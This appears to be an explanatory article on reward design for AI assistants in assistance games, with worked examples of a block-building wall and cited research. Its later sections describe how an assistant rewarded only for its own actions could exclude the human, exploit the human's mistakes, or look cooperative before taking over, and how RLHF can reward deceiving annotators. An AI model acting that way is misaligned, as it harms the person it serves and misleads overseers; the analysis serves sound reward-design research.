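# Reward specification for AI assistants that act alongside a human

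## An assistant, a human and a goal only the human knows

Reward specification means stating in numbers what an artificial agent should achieve. It matters most in reinforcement learning, a family of training methods in which a program tries actions, receives a numerical reward for the results, and shifts towards the behaviour that received more. When a program works alone, as a chess engine does, the designer can often base the reward directly on the task, such as one point for a win. Specifying a reward for an assistant is harder because it works alongside a person, in the same files or the same kitchen, towards a goal that only the person knows at the start. The person also causes much of what goes well and some of what goes badly, so the designer has to decide which results the assistant's reward should count.

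### Rewards, returns and policies

Suppose a player is building a wall in a computer game. The *state* is everything in the game that affects what happens next, including the positions of the blocks and the player. An *action* is something the player can do in one time step, such as placing a block, removing one or standing still. A *policy* is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. After every step the player receives a *reward*, which is a number. The states, actions and rewards, together with the probability of each next state given the current state and action, make up a *Markov decision process*, or MDP.

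An *episode* is a single run of the task from start to finish. The *return* is the sum of the rewards over an episode, with later rewards reduced by a *discount factor* γ between 0 and 1. The first step's reward counts in full, the second step's is multiplied by γ, and the third step's by γ². If γ is 0.95, a reward of 1 on the tenth step adds 0.95⁹, or about 0.63, to the return. A policy that maximises return will therefore tend to finish early, even without an explicit rule about speed.

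### The assistance game

An *assistance game* puts a second player into this picture and withholds the goal from it. Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, define the game by these parts:

- a set of states S;
- a set of actions Aᴴ for the human and a set Aᴿ for the assistant (the R stands for "robot"), which need not be the same;
- a set Θ of possible *reward parameters* θ, meaning any information that fixes the goal, such as the blueprint of a house or the tests that a finished program should pass;
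- a reward function R(s, aᴴ, aᴿ; θ), which both players share;
- a probability distribution over the first state and θ, and another over the next state given the present state and both actions;
- a discount factor γ.

At the start, chance draws a first state and a θ. The human sees θ and the assistant does not. On every step both players act, both actions together change the world, and the reward function assigns one number to the step. For a human policy πᴴ and an assistant policy πᴿ, the joint expected return over T steps is

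J(πᴴ, πᴿ) = E[ Σₜ γᵗ⁻¹ R(sₜ, aₜᴴ, aₜᴿ; θ) ],  t = 1, …, T,

where E stands for the average over everything that chance decides, including which goal the human turns out to have.

The human's policy takes the state and θ as input, while the assistant's takes the whole history of states and actions up to the present, because the present state alone can leave out evidence about the goal. Suppose the assistant places a block and the human takes it away. The wall is now exactly as it was two steps earlier, and only the history shows that the human did not want a block there. The history contains no rewards, because otherwise the assistant could learn the blueprint by placing blocks and checking whether the score went up or down, without paying attention to the human.

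Laidlaw and colleagues let the human's policy depend only on the state and θ, which they present as a simplification. Such a policy can't represent a person who notices that the assistant has misunderstood and changes course to make their goal clearer, because that person is reacting to the history. When the same researchers fitted models to recordings of real players, a model with memory predicted the players' actions better than one without.

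### Where the model comes from

The idea predates the name. *A Decision-Theoretic Model of Assistance*, by Fern, Natarajan and colleagues (2007), describes an assistant that watches a person pursue an unobserved goal and picks actions to keep the overall cost low. Their longer journal article under the same title, Fern and colleagues (2014), calls the model a *hidden-goal MDP*. The human and assistant take turns, either may pass, and the assistant maximises the total reward as seen from the human's side. The model takes the human's policy as given, and that policy "need not be optimal in any sense".

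*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) made the human a player whose policy is also to be chosen. Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning infers a person's reward function from their behaviour. This is a poor basis for assistance if the robot adopts that reward function as its own, because a robot that watched someone make coffee every morning would then try to get coffee for itself. In the cooperative version, the robot's objective is always to maximise the human's reward, and observation only improves its estimate of that reward. *Benefits of Assistance over Reward Learning* (Shah and colleagues, 2020) compared assistance with reward learning, and "assistance game" has since become the usual name for the whole family of models.

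*Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (2024) covers games in which each player sees only part of the world and either player may move first or both may move at once. In *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (2019), Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues drop the assumption that the human knows the reward function, and study a person who is still learning what they like. That is probably closer to many real requests for help. The standard definition, in which the human knows θ from the first step, suits tasks with a blueprint better than tasks where the person will recognize the right result when they see it.

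### With the human's policy fixed

Training an assistant usually begins with a *human model*, a policy πᴴ that stands in for the person. Once πᴴ is fixed, only the assistant has choices left to make. It can treat the human as a part of the world that moves blocks with certain probabilities. Those probabilities depend on θ, which the assistant cannot see, so its problem is a *partially observable Markov decision process* (POMDP), an MDP in which the decision-maker sees only part of the state. Laidlaw and colleagues credit Shah and colleagues with the general statement of this equivalence. Fern and colleagues had described their own model in a similar way, as a collection of MDPs, one for each goal, in which the assistant faces one of them without knowing which.

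In a POMDP the decision-maker keeps a *belief*, a probability for each possible value of the hidden part, and revises it by Bayes' rule. Here, after the human takes action aᴴ in state s, the new probability of each θ is proportional to the old probability times πᴴ(aᴴ | s, θ). Suppose the assistant gives equal probability to a blueprint with the door on the left and one with the door on the right, and the human then puts a block on the left. A human who wants the door on the right does this nine times in ten, and one who wants it on the left does it one time in ten, by mistake. The probability of a right-hand door therefore rises from 0.5 to 0.9. If this human instead always starts on the left, whatever the goal, and fixes the door afterwards, the block gives no information about the goal and the belief stays at 0.5. What an action reveals depends on what the human might have done under other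 goals, and *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) treats this as a distinctive feature of assistance games.

A *best response* to a human policy πᴴ is an assistant policy that makes J(πᴴ, πᴿ) as large as possible. Because it is defined relative to a particular πᴴ, an assistant can be a best response to a simulated builder and still misread a real one. Hadfield-Menell's dissertation, *The Principal-Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence* (2021), gives an extreme case in which the human uses actions purely as signals. Such strategies achieve optimal learning, but they can do arbitrarily badly if the robot decodes the signals differently from the way the human encodes them.

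Even so, finding a best response can be very hard. Fern and colleagues proved that the hidden-goal problem is PSPACE-complete, even when actions have fully predictable effects, so in practice nobody expects a fast general method. The proof relies on humans whose actions reveal practically nothing about the goal until the episode is over. Fern and colleagues call such cases pathological, and an assistant on a building site would rarely meet one, so the proof is little guide to how hard ordinary cases are.

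Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also reduced the larger problem of choosing both policies together to a POMDP. They imagine a coordinator who sees only what both players see and gives the human a complete rule of the form "if the goal is this, do that". The hidden state is then just the world state plus θ, which is much smaller than in general two-player problems with private information. But the number of possible rules grows exponentially with the number of goals. With five human actions and ten possible goals, there are 5¹⁰ rules, nearly ten million, at every step. Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018), in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, removed this exponential factor by using the human's full information.

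### A human inside the environment

Most of today's chat assistants learned partly from people who took no part in the task. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), these annotators judge the assistant's responses, a model learns to predict their judgements, and training pushes the assistant towards responses that the model scores highly. In an assistance game, the human has their own work to do, and the assistant's actions can help with it, duplicate it or get in its way.

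Laidlaw and colleagues argue that the game rewards different behavior from RLHF. RLHF can reward deception because an annotator who is fooled gives a high score. In the game, the reward depends on the human's goal θ and on what happened in the world, so misleading the human into believing that the wall is finished earns the assistant nothing. The assistant also gains by resolving its uncertainty about θ, since a block placed after a clarifying exchange is more likely to be right. The argument is sound for the game as defined, but it requires a reward that can be computed from the true θ. That is easy in simulation, because the training program generated the blueprint. For a real person with an unspoken goal, a designer has to find a substitute, and an assistant could learn to exploit the substitute's mistakes.

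Placing the human inside the model also gives the human a reason to teach. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues illustrate this with office supplies. A paperclip is worth θ and a staple 1 − θ, for some θ between 0 and 1 that only the human knows. The human moves first and makes two items in any mix. The robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose θ is 0.52 and the robot starts out treating all values of θ as equally likely. A human who ignores the robot makes two paperclips, worth 1.04, because one of each would be worth only 1.00. The robot infers that paperclips matter more and makes 90 of them, for a joint total of 47.84. If the human makes one of each instead, and the robot reads this as near-indifference, the robot makes 50 of each and the total is 51. By giving up 0.04 on the first two items, the human raises the joint total by 3.16. A model that treats human behaviour as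 fixed can describe this choice but cannot explain why the human would make it.

### The objective and the training reward

So far "reward" has had two meanings. The *objective* is what the assistant ought to maximise, which in an assistance game is J, the expected return of the shared reward. The *training reward* is the signal the learning algorithm receives. A designer can have good reasons to make the two differ. For example, a signal can be correct but too noisy to learn from.

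Doubling every reward leaves the best policy unchanged, but other differences between the specified reward and the designer's objective change what the assistant learns to aim for. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues cite a textbook example of a vacuum robot that earns reward each time it cleans up dirt. The designer wanted a clean floor, but the robot's optimal policy is to dump the same dirt and clean it up repeatedly. In his dissertation, Hadfield-Menell gives general conditions under which optimising any fixed but incomplete statement of a person's preferences leads to arbitrarily large losses for that person. This is a theorem about a model and doesn't establish how often real tasks meet its conditions, but it shows that a mostly correct reward doesn't guarantee a mostly good result.

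An assistant's training reward can depart from the objective in a less conspicuous way, through the choice of whose actions to count, even when every term in the reward is right. In Laidlaw and colleagues' Minecraft building game, each correct block is worth a point and each mistake minus one. They tried training an assistant on the reward from its own actions only, and noted that this no longer solves the assistance game.

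### The wall example

Such differences are easy to calculate in a small task. A wall needs ten blocks, and only the human has seen the blueprint θ that shows where they go. The rules are as follows.

- The human does one thing per step. Normally that is placing one correct block. If a wrong block is standing, the human removes it on the next step, and the removal takes up that step.
- The assistant acts on the same steps as the human. It can place a block, remove one or do nothing, and the two never reach for the same spot at the same moment.
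- Placing a correct block or removing a wrong one earns +1. Placing a wrong block or removing a correct one earns −1. Doing nothing earns 0.
- The discount factor is 0.95. Once the wall is complete and both players stop, there is nothing more to earn.

This scoring, which Laidlaw and colleagues use, measures progress. Each point means one fewer action is needed to reach the blueprint. The scoring also closes the vacuum robot's loophole. An assistant that removes a correct block and puts it back on the next step receives −1 and then 0.95, a net loss of 0.05. If the rules rewarded correct placements without penalizing removals, the same trick would earn 0.95 each time.

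A human who works alone places one block per step for ten steps. The return is 1 + 0.95 + 0.95² + … + 0.95⁹, or about 8.03. Measured by the shared reward, an assistant is useful if the pair gets a higher return than that.

Suppose the human places a correct block in the wall, which is worth +1, while the assistant stands still. If the assistant is trained on the *shared reward*, which counts the effects of both players' actions, it receives +1. An *own-action reward*, which counts only the effects of the assistant's own actions, gives it 0. A *difference reward*, which is the shared reward minus what it would have been had the assistant done nothing, also gives 0 here, but it differs from the own-action reward once the assistant's action changes what the human does next. A designer might also want to subtract a penalty for the human's effort, since the human did all the work.

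## Rewarding the assistant for what both of them do

In their Minecraft game, Laidlaw and colleagues compute the shared reward from the *edit distance* d(s, θ), the smallest number of placements and removals needed to turn the state s into the blueprint θ. The reward for a step is the fall in this distance, d(s, θ) − d(s′, θ), where s′ is the state after both players have acted.

In this game the reward splits into a part for each player:

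R(s, aᴴ, aᴿ; θ) = Rᴴ(s, aᴴ; θ) + Rᴿ(s, aᴿ; θ).

A designer could therefore drop the human's part, Rᴴ, and train the assistant on Rᴿ alone. Anyone arguing for the shared reward has to explain why Rᴴ should stay.

### The argument for sharing

The argument starts from the assistant's purpose, which is to serve the human's goal. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues contrast this with the *principal–agent problem* in economics, where an employer must design incentives for people with desires of their own. A bonus for the whole team's output may tempt an employee to let colleagues do the work. An artificial assistant has no desire to rest unless its reward creates one, so this reason for measuring individual output does not apply.

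The human's own actions also serve the goal. Someone who wants a ten-block wall wants all ten blocks in place, including the ones they place themselves. The shared reward takes both players' actions as inputs, so it can also include who places which block if the human cares about that, perhaps because they want to place the last one.

Finally, the assistant can affect how well the human acts. Rᴴ depends on the state, which the assistant's earlier actions helped to produce. An assistant trained without Rᴴ will therefore ignore some of the ways its behaviour affects the human's goal.

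This last premise fails when the assistant's actions can't change Rᴴ. For example, if the human and the assistant fill separate shelves and neither can help or hinder the other, the designer can drop Rᴴ without changing the best policy. In most requests for help, however, the assistant's actions do affect Rᴴ. The argument also concerns only the objective, not the training reward.

### Help that places no blocks

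Fetching materials is a simple example of what Rᴴ adds. Laidlaw and colleagues built a version of their game in which players collect blocks from a stock at one side and can give them to each other. They ran their experiments on another version, with unlimited blocks, which they considered harder because the assistant can't help just by fetching.

In a variant of the wall example, the human must spend a step fetching each block before placing it. With a discount factor of 0.95, a human working alone gets a return of 6.25. If the assistant brings one block per step, the human fetches only the first and then places a block on every later step, which raises the return to 7.62. The assistant has placed nothing, so a count of its own correct blocks stays at zero. Fetching also doesn't require knowing the blueprint, so it is a safe way to help early on, when the assistant has little idea what θ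 is.

Keeping out of the way matters for the same reason. In the original wall example, an assistant that stands in the human's path for the first step lowers the return from 8.03 to 7.62. The assistant's own block count is zero whether or not it moves aside, so a reward based only on its own actions gives it no reason to move and may even reward it for crowding the human out.

Questions are more complicated, because a good answer helps the assistant place its own blocks. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues describe a person teaching a robot to make coffee. The person might show the robot where the spare supplies are, and the robot might ask what the button with the steam symbol does. Neither needs a separate reward for teaching or learning, since both activities raise the reward they share.

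The shared reward also makes a question worthwhile only if the human can answer it quickly. Suppose the assistant asks about the blueprint on the first step, while the human places a block, and the human then stops building to answer. If a one-step answer tells the assistant everything it needs to know, the pair can place the other nine blocks two at a time, for a return of 8.43. If the answer takes two steps, the return is 8.06, barely better than the 8.03 with an idle assistant. With a three-step answer, it drops to 7.71, which is worse than if the assistant had stayed idle. An assistant rewarded only for its own correct blocks would still prefer asking to standing idle, because the human's lost steps don't reduce its reward.

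An assistant can also help by giving the human information. Chan and colleagues modelled a robot helping a person who is still learning what they like, where only the person experiences the results of each option. The researchers found that robots with good policies tended to try options first so that the person could learn about them, then watch what the person chose, and finally stick with the option that seemed best. The early trials were useful mainly because they improved the person's later choices.

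### Why an idle assistant can score ten

The shared reward has an awkward property when there is no discounting. Write D₀ for the distance to the blueprint at the start and Dₜ for the distance after step t. The reward on step t is Dₜ₋₁ − Dₜ, so over n steps the rewards add up to

(D₀ − D₁) + (D₁ − D₂) + … + (Dₙ₋₁ − Dₙ) = D₀ − Dₙ.

Every distance except the first and last is added once and subtracted once, so it cancels out in a *telescoping sum*. The return therefore equals the starting distance minus the final distance, regardless of who did the work or how long it took.

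The wall starts ten blocks from completion and ends at zero, so the return is 10. A perfect assistant scores 10, but so does one that never moves, or one that puts up a wrong block and waits for the human to take it down.

Discounting separates them. If the players finish the wall, the discounted return is

D₀ − (1 − γ)(D₁ + γD₂ + γ²D₃ + …).

With γ at 0.95, each step brings a penalty of 0.05 for every block still missing after it, and later penalties are discounted as usual. A human alone leaves nine blocks missing after the first step, then eight, then seven, and so on, for a total penalty of 1.97. A perfect pair leaves eight, six, four and two, for a total of 0.95. The table gives the resulting returns for three values of γ.

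| Assistant's behaviour | γ = 1 | γ = 0.99 | γ = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stands idle | 10 | 9.56 | 8.03 |
| Places one correct block per step | 10 | 9.80 | 9.05 |
| Places one wrong block on the first step, then stands idle | 10 | 9.47 | 7.62 |

The 9.05 is an upper limit because it assumes the assistant knows the blueprint from the start. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* uses the same kind of value in its calculations, based on a hypothetical human and robot who both know the goal and act as a "hive mind". A real assistant has to spend time working out the goal and will usually fall short of this limit.

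The whole incentive to help on this wall therefore comes from discounting. Perfect help is worth 1.02 when γ is 0.95 and 0.24 when γ is 0.99. A designer who chooses γ to make training more stable also sets how much the assistant gains by helping.

Other features of a task can also give a helpful assistant a higher return than an unhelpful one. If the episode ends after five steps, a human alone gets an undiscounted return of 5 and a perfect pair gets 10. The helpful assistant would also get a higher return if there were a penalty for each human action. The same is true if the human never finishes alone, since the final distance then depends on the assistant.

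Laidlaw and colleagues used a discount factor of 0.95, which rewards speed. The simulated human in their first experiments completed only about 71% of a house when building alone, so the assistant could also earn reward by getting more of the house built. But their episodes could run for 1,500 steps, and at that discount factor a reward 100 steps away has less than 1% of its full weight. The discount that favours speed on a ten-block wall therefore gives an assistant on a long job little reason to prepare for anything far ahead.

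### Who pays for the clean-up

One objection is that the shared reward doesn't account for the human's effort in cleaning up the assistant's mistakes. The assistant loses a point when it places a wrong block, but gets the point back when the human removes the block. Without discounting, the mistake doesn't lower the assistant's total reward.

With discounting, it lowers the return on the wall by 0.40, exactly as much as delaying the human by one step. That is still a small penalty. Suppose the assistant guesses at one block on the first step and then stands idle. A correct guess raises the return from 8.03 to 8.40, and a wrong guess lowers it to 7.62. To maximize the return, the assistant should therefore guess whenever it is more than about 52% sure, but few people would want a helper who is wrong almost half the time.

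Guessing is even more attractive because the human's reaction also gives the assistant information. A guess at even odds lowers the assistant's reward by only 0.016 on average, so the assistant may do better to place a block it is unsure about and see whether the human removes it than to use a whole step to ask a question. This isn't always bad for the human. In one of Laidlaw and colleagues' examples, the assistant built the walls of a house too high and the human broke one block. The assistant then worked out the right height and removed the other extra blocks itself, which saved the human several more corrections.

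The objection holds against a reward that counts only blocks. It isn't a reason to leave out the human's actions, because the designer has to count them to penalize the effort of cleaning up. If people mind removing blocks more than they mind losing a step, the designer should add a penalty for that to the shared reward.

### The same reward with different humans

Another objection is that the shared reward doesn't settle what the assistant should do, because the assistant's best response depends on which policy it assumes the human follows.

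*Corrigible Assistance in One Round* works through a case with two possible shapes, here called A and B. Two blocks are standing and the human moves next. If the human wants A, the only good move is to put a block at the side. If the human wants B, putting it on top is equally good.

If the robot assumes that the human acts as if alone, it treats a block at the side as twice as likely under A as under B. A prior probability of b for A then becomes 2b/(1 + b). When b is 0.3, the updated probability is only 0.46, so the robot still completes B even though the human wants A. A block on top would make the robot more confident in B. Whenever b is below one third, a human who wants A has no move that stops the robot from building B.

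A robot that expects the human to send signals can avoid this. Someone who wanted B and knew the robot was watching would have a reason to put the block on top, because that leaves no doubt that they want B. A block at the side is then strong evidence for A. The reward is the same in both cases, and only the robot's assumption about the human has changed.

Chan and colleagues found that the people who do best alone are not always the easiest to help. One of their simulated humans repeats an option after a success and switches at random after a failure. Alone, it never stops returning to inferior options. But its choices reveal every result to the robot, so together the two can match the long-run performance of an optimal learner who sees the results directly.

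A wrong assumption about how the person behaves can undo this kind of benefit. A robot that copies the person's most frequent choice does well if the person already tends to pick the best option. But if the person is still learning and gives up on a good option after early bad luck, the pair can get stuck on a worse one permanently. Laidlaw and colleagues saw a similar sensitivity when they trained assistants with eight different human models and tested each assistant with all eight. The assistants trained with purely reward-maximising human models did worst.

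No choice of reward removes this dependence, since even a count of the assistant's own blocks depends on which blocks the human leaves for it. But the objection does identify a gap in the specification. In the example with two shapes, the robot built the wrong thing even though the reward was right, so a designer who has specified the shared reward still has to get the human model right.

### Learning from a common reward

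Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, ask whether a human and an assistant can learn, by playing together, the policies that their shared reward favours. Their game has T separate rounds. In each round, the human sees a goal θ and acts. The assistant sees the action but not the goal, and responds. Both then receive the same reward, between 0 and 1.

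They measure success by *assistance regret*. This is α times the total that the best fixed pair of policies, chosen with hindsight, would have earned over all T rounds, minus what the players actually earned, where α is between 0 and 1. If this regret grows more slowly than T, the average shortfall per round shrinks towards zero, and in the long run the players earn at least a fraction α of the best total.

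Ananthakrishnan and colleagues give efficient learning algorithms for which α is 1 − 1/e, or about 63%. The regret grows roughly as T^(3/4), so the players need about sixteen times as many rounds to halve the average shortfall. If they agree beforehand on a code that lets the human announce a new assistant policy through actions, the regret grows roughly as the square root of T, and they need only about four times as many rounds. The researchers also prove that no efficient algorithm can guarantee a larger fraction in every game if RP and NP differ, as is widely conjectured in complexity theory.

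The limit comes from having too few signals. Suppose the human can communicate only by holding up one of five cards, and the assistant has a hundred possible responses, each satisfying some of the human's possible goals. The pair must assign one response to each card so that the five responses together satisfy as many goals as possible. This is the *maximum coverage* problem, and Uriel Feige proved in 1998 that guaranteeing more than 1 − 1/e of the best coverage is NP-hard.

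The algorithms reach this limit because the responses have diminishing returns. A new response adds less when the others already satisfy many of the same goals, a property called *submodularity*. The algorithm first solves an easier problem in which each card can stand for a mixture of responses, and then picks one response per card at random, in proportion to the mixture. Suppose a goal depends on k cards, each of which has a 1/k chance of getting a response that satisfies it. If the picks are independent, the probability that none of them satisfies the goal is (1 − 1/k)ᵏ. This is 0.33 for five cards and rises toward 1/e, about 0.37, as k grows, so the goal is satisfied at least 63% of the time.

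The guarantee covers the worst case, and many games will allow better results. It assumes that the human follows a prescribed learning algorithm, which does most of the planning for both players. Few real people would follow such an algorithm. It also assumes that the assistant sees the reward after every round, although in the standard assistance game it sees no rewards during play.

The guarantee also requires the sequence of goals to be fixed before play begins. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues show that if an adversary can choose each goal after studying the earlier rounds, there are games in which every learning algorithm fails. In one such game, with ten goals and nine signals, the players do at least 0.4 worse per round on average than the best fixed pair. People are not adversaries, but their wishes change in response to the help they get, and the guarantee doesn't cover that.

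This theory also does not cover the wall. Each round is a single exchange, so the players can trace every reward to one pair of actions. Building a house from a blueprint is a long interaction under one fixed goal, which Ananthakrishnan and colleagues leave for future work.

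## Rewarding the assistant only for its own actions

The own-action reward keeps Rᴿ, the assistant's part of the shared reward, and drops Rᴴ, the human's part. On the wall, the assistant is still scored as usual on its own placements and removals, but not on the human's. An idle assistant now scores 0 instead of 8.03, so it has a clear reason to work, but it also has a reason to keep the human from working.

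### Which rewards split

An own-action reward requires a shared reward that splits into one part for the assistant's actions and one for the human's. The value of the assistant's action on a step therefore can't depend on what the human does on the same step. Placing blocks meets this condition because the two players never reach for the same spot, so a correct block is worth +1 whatever the human is doing elsewhere. If both could fill the same gap at once, the wall would gain only one correct block, but two separate counts would add up to 2.

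Splitting the reward into one part for the human's actions and another for the assistant's also requires a zero point for each part. Otherwise, a designer could add an amount that depends only on the state to one part and subtract it from the other without changing the sum. The rule that doing nothing earns 0 sets both zero points.

The reward for carrying a table can't be split into a sum of one term for the human's action, Rᴴ, and one for the assistant's, Rᴿ. Suppose the table moves only if both lift, which earns a reward of 1, and every other combination earns 0. If the reward did split, the rewards for "both lift" and "neither lifts" would add up to Rᴴ(lift) + Rᴿ(lift) + Rᴴ(rest) + Rᴿ(rest), and so would the rewards for the two cases in which only one lifts. But the first two rewards add up to 1 and the other two add up to 0, so no such split exists.

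Some joint rewards can be split into individual rewards more accurately than others. *Multi-agent Markov Entanglement* (2025) measures this by the smallest error left when a sum of individual rewards replaces the joint reward, weighted by how often each situation occurs. For the table, if all four combinations are equally common, even the best sum is off by a quarter of a point on average. In an example of overlapping work from *Locality Matters* (2021), two agents jointly earn 1 if either or both occupy a landmark. A sum of individual rewards wrongly gave 2 when both occupied it. Adding a term that depended on both agents corrected the error, but a designer who adds such a term has to decide whether to include it in the assistant's reward.

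Much ordinary collaboration is more like the table example than the wall example. If the human writes one half of a program and the assistant writes the other, each half may be unable to run without the other. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues avoid this problem by letting the reward be any function of the human's and the assistant's actions.

Even when the reward splits into Rᴴ and Rᴿ, the designer can keep both parts. Laidlaw and colleagues use the split to reduce noise in their assistant's planning. They estimate Rᴴ from the assistant's belief after the human's action, because that action carries information about θ. They can estimate Rᴿ from the belief before the assistant's own action, which carries no such information. The estimated total is the same on average, and the assistant still aims to maximize the shared reward.

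### What the human's work costs the assistant

Write Jᴴ and Jᴿ for the expected returns from the two parts. Since the parts add up on every step and the same discount applies to both, J = Jᴴ + Jᴿ, and therefore

Jᴿ(πᴴ, πᴿ) = J(πᴴ, πᴿ) − Jᴴ(πᴴ, πᴿ).

The own-action return is the shared return minus the human's contribution, so for any given shared return, the assistant gets one point less for each point the human contributes. The assistant can also gain by lowering the shared return, if the human's contribution falls by more than the shared return does.

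Suppose the assistant knows the blueprint. If both players build, each places five blocks in five steps, and the assistant earns 1 + 0.95 + … + 0.95⁴, or 4.52. If it can keep the human from building and place all ten blocks itself, it earns 8.03, while the joint return falls from 9.05 to 8.03.

| What happens on the wall | Human's part | Assistant's part | Shared return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both build | 4.52 | 4.52 | 9.05 |
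| Assistant stands idle | 8.03 | 0 | 8.03 |
| Assistant shuts the human out at once | 0 | 8.03 | 8.03 |
| Assistant spends three steps shutting the human out | 2.85 | 5.17 | 8.03 |

The shared reward ranks idling and exclusion equally, because one player builds the whole wall in either case, but the own-action reward ranks idling last and exclusion first.

Laidlaw and colleagues, who use the own-action reward themselves, warn in a footnote that it could lead the assistant to hold the human back so as to do the work itself. *Collective Intelligence, Data Routing and Braess' Paradox* (2011) gives a general test. A system is *factored* if a change that raises an agent's private reward can never lower the result for the whole system. The shared reward passes because the private reward and the system's result are the same number, but the own-action reward fails on the ten-block wall.

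Excluding the human usually takes some effort. In the table's last row, the assistant spends three steps putting up a barrier outside the wall while the human places three blocks. It then places the other seven alone and still earns more than it would by cooperating. If the barrier takes four steps, the assistant earns 4.32 and would earn more by cooperating. Distracting the human with a wrong block is also worse than cooperating. The assistant loses a point and a turn to make the human lose one turn, and its return falls to 3.30.

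### Agents that learned to exclude others

Reinforcement learning can find such strategies without any direct reward for them. In *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017) trained pairs of agents in a game called Gathering. Each agent earned a reward of 1 for every apple it collected. It could also fire a beam that removed the other agent from the game for a while after two hits. Hits earned no reward, so the only reason to fire was to get more apples.

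After 40 million training steps, the agents fired often when apples grew back slowly or when a hit removed the rival for a long time. They fired less when apples were plentiful. According to *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2026), aggression in its version of the game wastes time and reduces total welfare.

Even a penalty for harming others may not prevent it. In a survival game in *Scalable Centralized Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Policy Gradients* (2018), agents lost a small amount of reward for killing another agent. They collected food and left each other alone when there were 225 of them, but when 630 were competing for food, those near it rushed to eat it and those further away started killing.

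Exclusion isn't always wasteful. *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation* (2017) describes an experiment in which twelve agents harvested a resource they could exhaust, and only one of them had a beam. That agent kept the others out of a territory, earned more than they did and generally maintained a healthy stock there, while the others mostly failed to harvest sustainably. Likewise, the shared reward might favour keeping a human away from the wall if they were wrecking it, but the own-action reward favours keeping them away even when they build perfectly.

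None of these agents was an assistant, and the designers had given them weapons, so we can't infer from these experiments how often a building assistant would learn to obstruct someone. They do show that an agent rewarded only for what it collects can learn to exclude others, and that scarcity makes this more likely.

Agents trained only on their own rewards can end up competing, even when those rewards sum to the group's reward. In *Potential-based Credit Assignment for Cooperative RL-based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, Ayvaz, Cheng and Hao (2023) train simulated road users to make a self-driving car crash into them, and define the global reward as the sum of the agents' local rewards. They describe training each agent on its local reward alone as "fully competitive", since each then tries to maximise its own total.

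### Earning points from the human's mistakes

Suppose the human accidentally removes a correct block and the assistant puts it back on the next step. The shared reward for these two actions is −1 + 0.95 = −0.05. If the assistant is rewarded only for its own actions, it gets +0.95, even though the wall is back where it started.

Under the wall's scoring, a single player cannot gain reward by removing a block and replacing it. But the assistant can gain reward this way if the human removes the block and the reward counts only the replacement. In the extreme case, the human removes a block on every step after the first and the assistant places another. The wall never gets beyond one block, but the assistant's return approaches 20, more than double what it could get by finishing the wall.

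Few people would keep that up, but a milder version is plausible. An assistant might place a correct block so early that it looks like a mistake, such as a roof block before there are walls. If the human removes it, the assistant can earn a second point by putting it back later. It has no reason to choose a clearer order of work, or to warn the human before they remove something they need. Under the shared reward, the assistant would lose a point for the human's mistake, so it would have a reason to do both.

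### When the omission is harmless

If the assistant cannot change the human's expected contribution, then Jᴴ is a constant C, and the identity becomes Jᴿ = J − C. The two objectives therefore rank all assistant policies in the same order.

One requirement for rewarding the assistant only for its own actions is *transition independence*, a condition from research on planning for teams. *A Bilinear Programming Approach for Multiagent Planning* (2014) explains it as a situation in which no agent can influence the other agents' transitions. *Decentralized Control of Cooperative Systems* (2011) defines it formally by dividing the state into one component for each agent, where each component changes only through its own agent's actions and chance. A human and an assistant filling separate shelves could satisfy this condition.

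Transition independence isn't enough. *Communication-Based Decomposition Mechanisms for Decentralized MDPs* (2011) notes that the system's reward need not be independent too. Two rovers on opposite sides of a crater can't move each other, but if both photograph the same distant peak, the second picture may add little. *Solving Transition-Independent Multi-agent MDPs with Sparse Interactions (Extended version)* (2015) shows that the agents' future values separate when both kinds of independence hold. Reward independence can begin partway through a task, once the agents' earlier choices have ruled out any further interaction. With a real person, separation also requires that they don't react to the assistant. If the human at the other shelf stops to watch, Jᴴ changes even though the assistant hasn't touched anything.

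Splitting the reward on each step doesn't make the human's contribution constant either. In Cleanup, another game that *Beyond Scalar Rewards* uses, an agent gets 1 for each apple it collects, but apples grow back only while a river is clean enough. An agent that removes waste loses 1, and everyone benefits. Each reward belongs clearly to one agent, yet one agent's cleaning affects how many apples the others can collect, and a purely selfish agent leaves the cleaning to them.

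Finite tasks break the condition in a more basic way. The wall needs ten correct blocks, so each block the assistant places is one the human can't. Even a fully considerate assistant reduces the human's part from 8.03 to 4.52 just by building alongside them. Without discounting, the shared return of a finished wall is always 10, and the assistant's own-action return is 10 minus the human's contribution. The reward then measures only how the two divided the work, so the assistant's incentive to build is the same as its incentive to exclude the human.

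If the work never ran out, both players could place a correct block on every step. Each would earn 20, and the assistant would gain nothing by stopping the human. On a wall of 100 blocks, the assistant earns 18.46 by cooperating and 19.88 by excluding the human, a gain of only 1.42. But exclusion cuts the joint return from 36.92 to 19.88. The assistant has less incentive to exclude the human on a long task than on a short one, but doing so reduces the joint return by much more.

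### Counting part of the human's work

A designer could compromise by counting the human's part at a reduced weight, 1 − α:

Rᴿ + (1 − α)Rᴴ = (1 − α)R + αRᴿ.

This mixes the shared and own-action rewards. Setting α to 0 gives the shared reward, and setting it to 1 gives the own-action reward.

On the wall, cooperation earns the assistant 9.05 − 4.52α, while exclusion earns it 8.03 whatever α is, so cooperation earns more only when α is below about 0.23. The exact limit is 1 − γ⁵, because a cooperating pair needs five steps. If γ rises to 0.99, the limit drops to about 0.05, so raising the discount factor can make a safe weight unsafe.

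Even an α of 0.23 is too high, because the assistant can wait before it excludes the human. With γ at 0.95 and two blocks left, the assistant earns 2 − α by sharing them and 1.95 by placing both itself, so α must be below 0.05 for it to have no incentive to exclude the human at any stage. At α = 0.2, its best plan is to build alongside the human for three steps and then place the last four blocks alone, so it would look fully cooperative to a designer who watched only the start of an episode.

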